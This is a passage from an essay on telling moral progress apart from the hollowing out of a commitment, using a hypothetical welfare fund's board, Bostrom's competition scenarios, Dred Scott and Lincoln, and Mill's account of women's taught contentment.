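In an invented example, two communities start with equal wealth. One reinvests nearly everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends more on concerts and family life and grows by 4%. After 100 years the second community has 28% of their combined wealth, and after 500 years it has less than 1%. It is still far richer than it used to be, so slower growth alone does no harm. But it could be harmed if both communities need something scarce, such as land or energy, and the faster-growing one can outbid it for the whole supply.

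Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts. They depend on intense competition in which consciousness or enjoyment is a net disadvantage. Natural selection has preserved both so far, but they may not survive once minds can be redesigned. He thinks people could prevent this only by coordinating, and that reliable control might require what he calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This could be a democratic world government, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. A singleton could tax the most ruthless competitors and support those who spent time on worthwhile activities. But it would also have the power that C. S. Lewis feared, so preventing one kind of loss might increase the risk of the other.

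The fund's numerical target gives little protection against this. If no conscious minds remain, there is no welfare to average, so the figure can't fall below 6. If the board counted the components as human and asked how satisfied they were, the components might report whatever number suited their owners.

### How similar changes can be moral progress

A trustee who learned to suspect every new reading would have opposed some of the best changes in history. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), U.S. Chief Justice Roger Taney conceded that the words "all men are created equal" in the Declaration of Independence would seem to cover the whole human family, but he held that the men who wrote them had not meant to include enslaved Africans. Abraham Lincoln replied the same year that those men had set a standard for a free society to keep approaching, even if it never fully met it. Taney claimed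 to be preserving the original meaning, but Lincoln's reading was plainly better.

Each of the board's four routes resembles a change that most people would welcome. A board that had counted only the forty enhanced people could start counting the other sixty. If an earlier board had included a wife's obedience in its measure of her welfare, a later one would be right to drop it. Doctors change people's desires when they treat depression, and the programme in Andhra Pradesh changed what the women wanted. Hospitals change who judges quality of life when they start asking patients instead of relying on doctors' estimates.

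We therefore can't identify hollowing out by which part of the commitment changed, or by the direction of the change. Approving every change that counts more people, for instance, wouldn't work. If the board added a thousand contented machines to the population and scored each at 9, the average would rise to almost 8.7, but the sixty would be no better off.

### Signs that separate growth from hollowing out

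Three questions can help show whether a new reading of a commitment keeps its content. Did the people who lose under the new reading have a say in it? Could anyone explain the reasons for it to the people who wrote the commitment? Does whoever decides on the change gain from it?

The twenty people who failed the board's reasoning test lost their place in the charter without a hearing, which is a good reason to distrust the test. But giving people a say can't mean giving them a veto. Slaveholders lost a great deal through emancipation, and many fought a war to prevent it. Losing protection for oneself, as the twenty would, should count for much more than losing power over other people, as the slaveholders did. If the board waits until the sixty have stopped hoping for anything better, they may vote for whatever it proposes, so it would have to ask them earlier and tell them what other people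 have. Infants and people not yet born can't take part, so somebody else would have to argue for them.

The founders could understand the explanation for a change without being persuaded by it. C. S. Lewis, who thought morality could change, held that a legitimate reformer shows that a rule conflicts with one its defenders consider more fundamental. Suppose one of the founders had wanted to exclude foreigners. A trustee could have told her that foreigners get ill and love their children just as her own family did, and she would have recognized this as a reason even if she resented it. If the board told her that it had dropped agency because agency was hard to measure, she would understand the explanation, but she could fairly answer that the board should find a better way to measure it.

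This question has two weaknesses. Clever trustees can find a plausible-sounding reason for almost anything, and enhanced people might make a real discovery that no founder could have followed. Yudkowsky's caution about recommendations that people can't follow suggests that the board shouldn't use reasons the founders couldn't have understood to justify taking away help that people already receive.

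Whether the judge gains is often the easiest thing to find out. Nussbaum quotes Mill's argument in *The Subjection of Women* that men wanted women's sentiments as well as their obedience, and so used the whole force of education to teach women to submit. Men then had a strong interest in taking women's apparent contentment at face value. The board is in a similar position, since all four routes free it from a breach. The enhanced also gain if the money that would have gone to clinics pays for concerts instead.

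People rarely invent a reading that makes their own promises harder to keep, so such a reading deserves some extra trust. The officials in Andhra Pradesh, for example, ran a programme that produced citizens who complained to the government. A board that starts counting the sixty after years of counting only the forty sees its average fall from 8 to 5.6, which puts it in breach. Still, people who gain from a reading can be right, as the women who campaigned for the vote were. A judge's interest in the result is a reason to get a second opinion from someone without a stake in it, but it doesn't show that the judge is mistaken.

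The worst arrangement is one in which the judge gains and the people who lose have no say. The board's reasoning test and asking only the enhanced both fit that description. So does dropping agency, unless the board consults the sixty first. A voluntary programme that teaches people to want less is harder to classify, because some of them may sincerely prefer a simpler life. The trustees could offer both the programme and the clinic, and see how many people still chose the programme.

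None of these questions would reveal the slow losses Bostrom describes, since nobody proposes them and there may be no judge to suspect. The trustees would notice such losses only if they kept calculating welfare the old way. Statisticians who change a definition often publish the old and new series side by side for a while, and the board could do the same. Its annual report would then show 5.6 next to 6.8. The whole difference comes from the sixty unmodified people's scores, so the trustees should be ready to explain to them why the higher figure is the right one.
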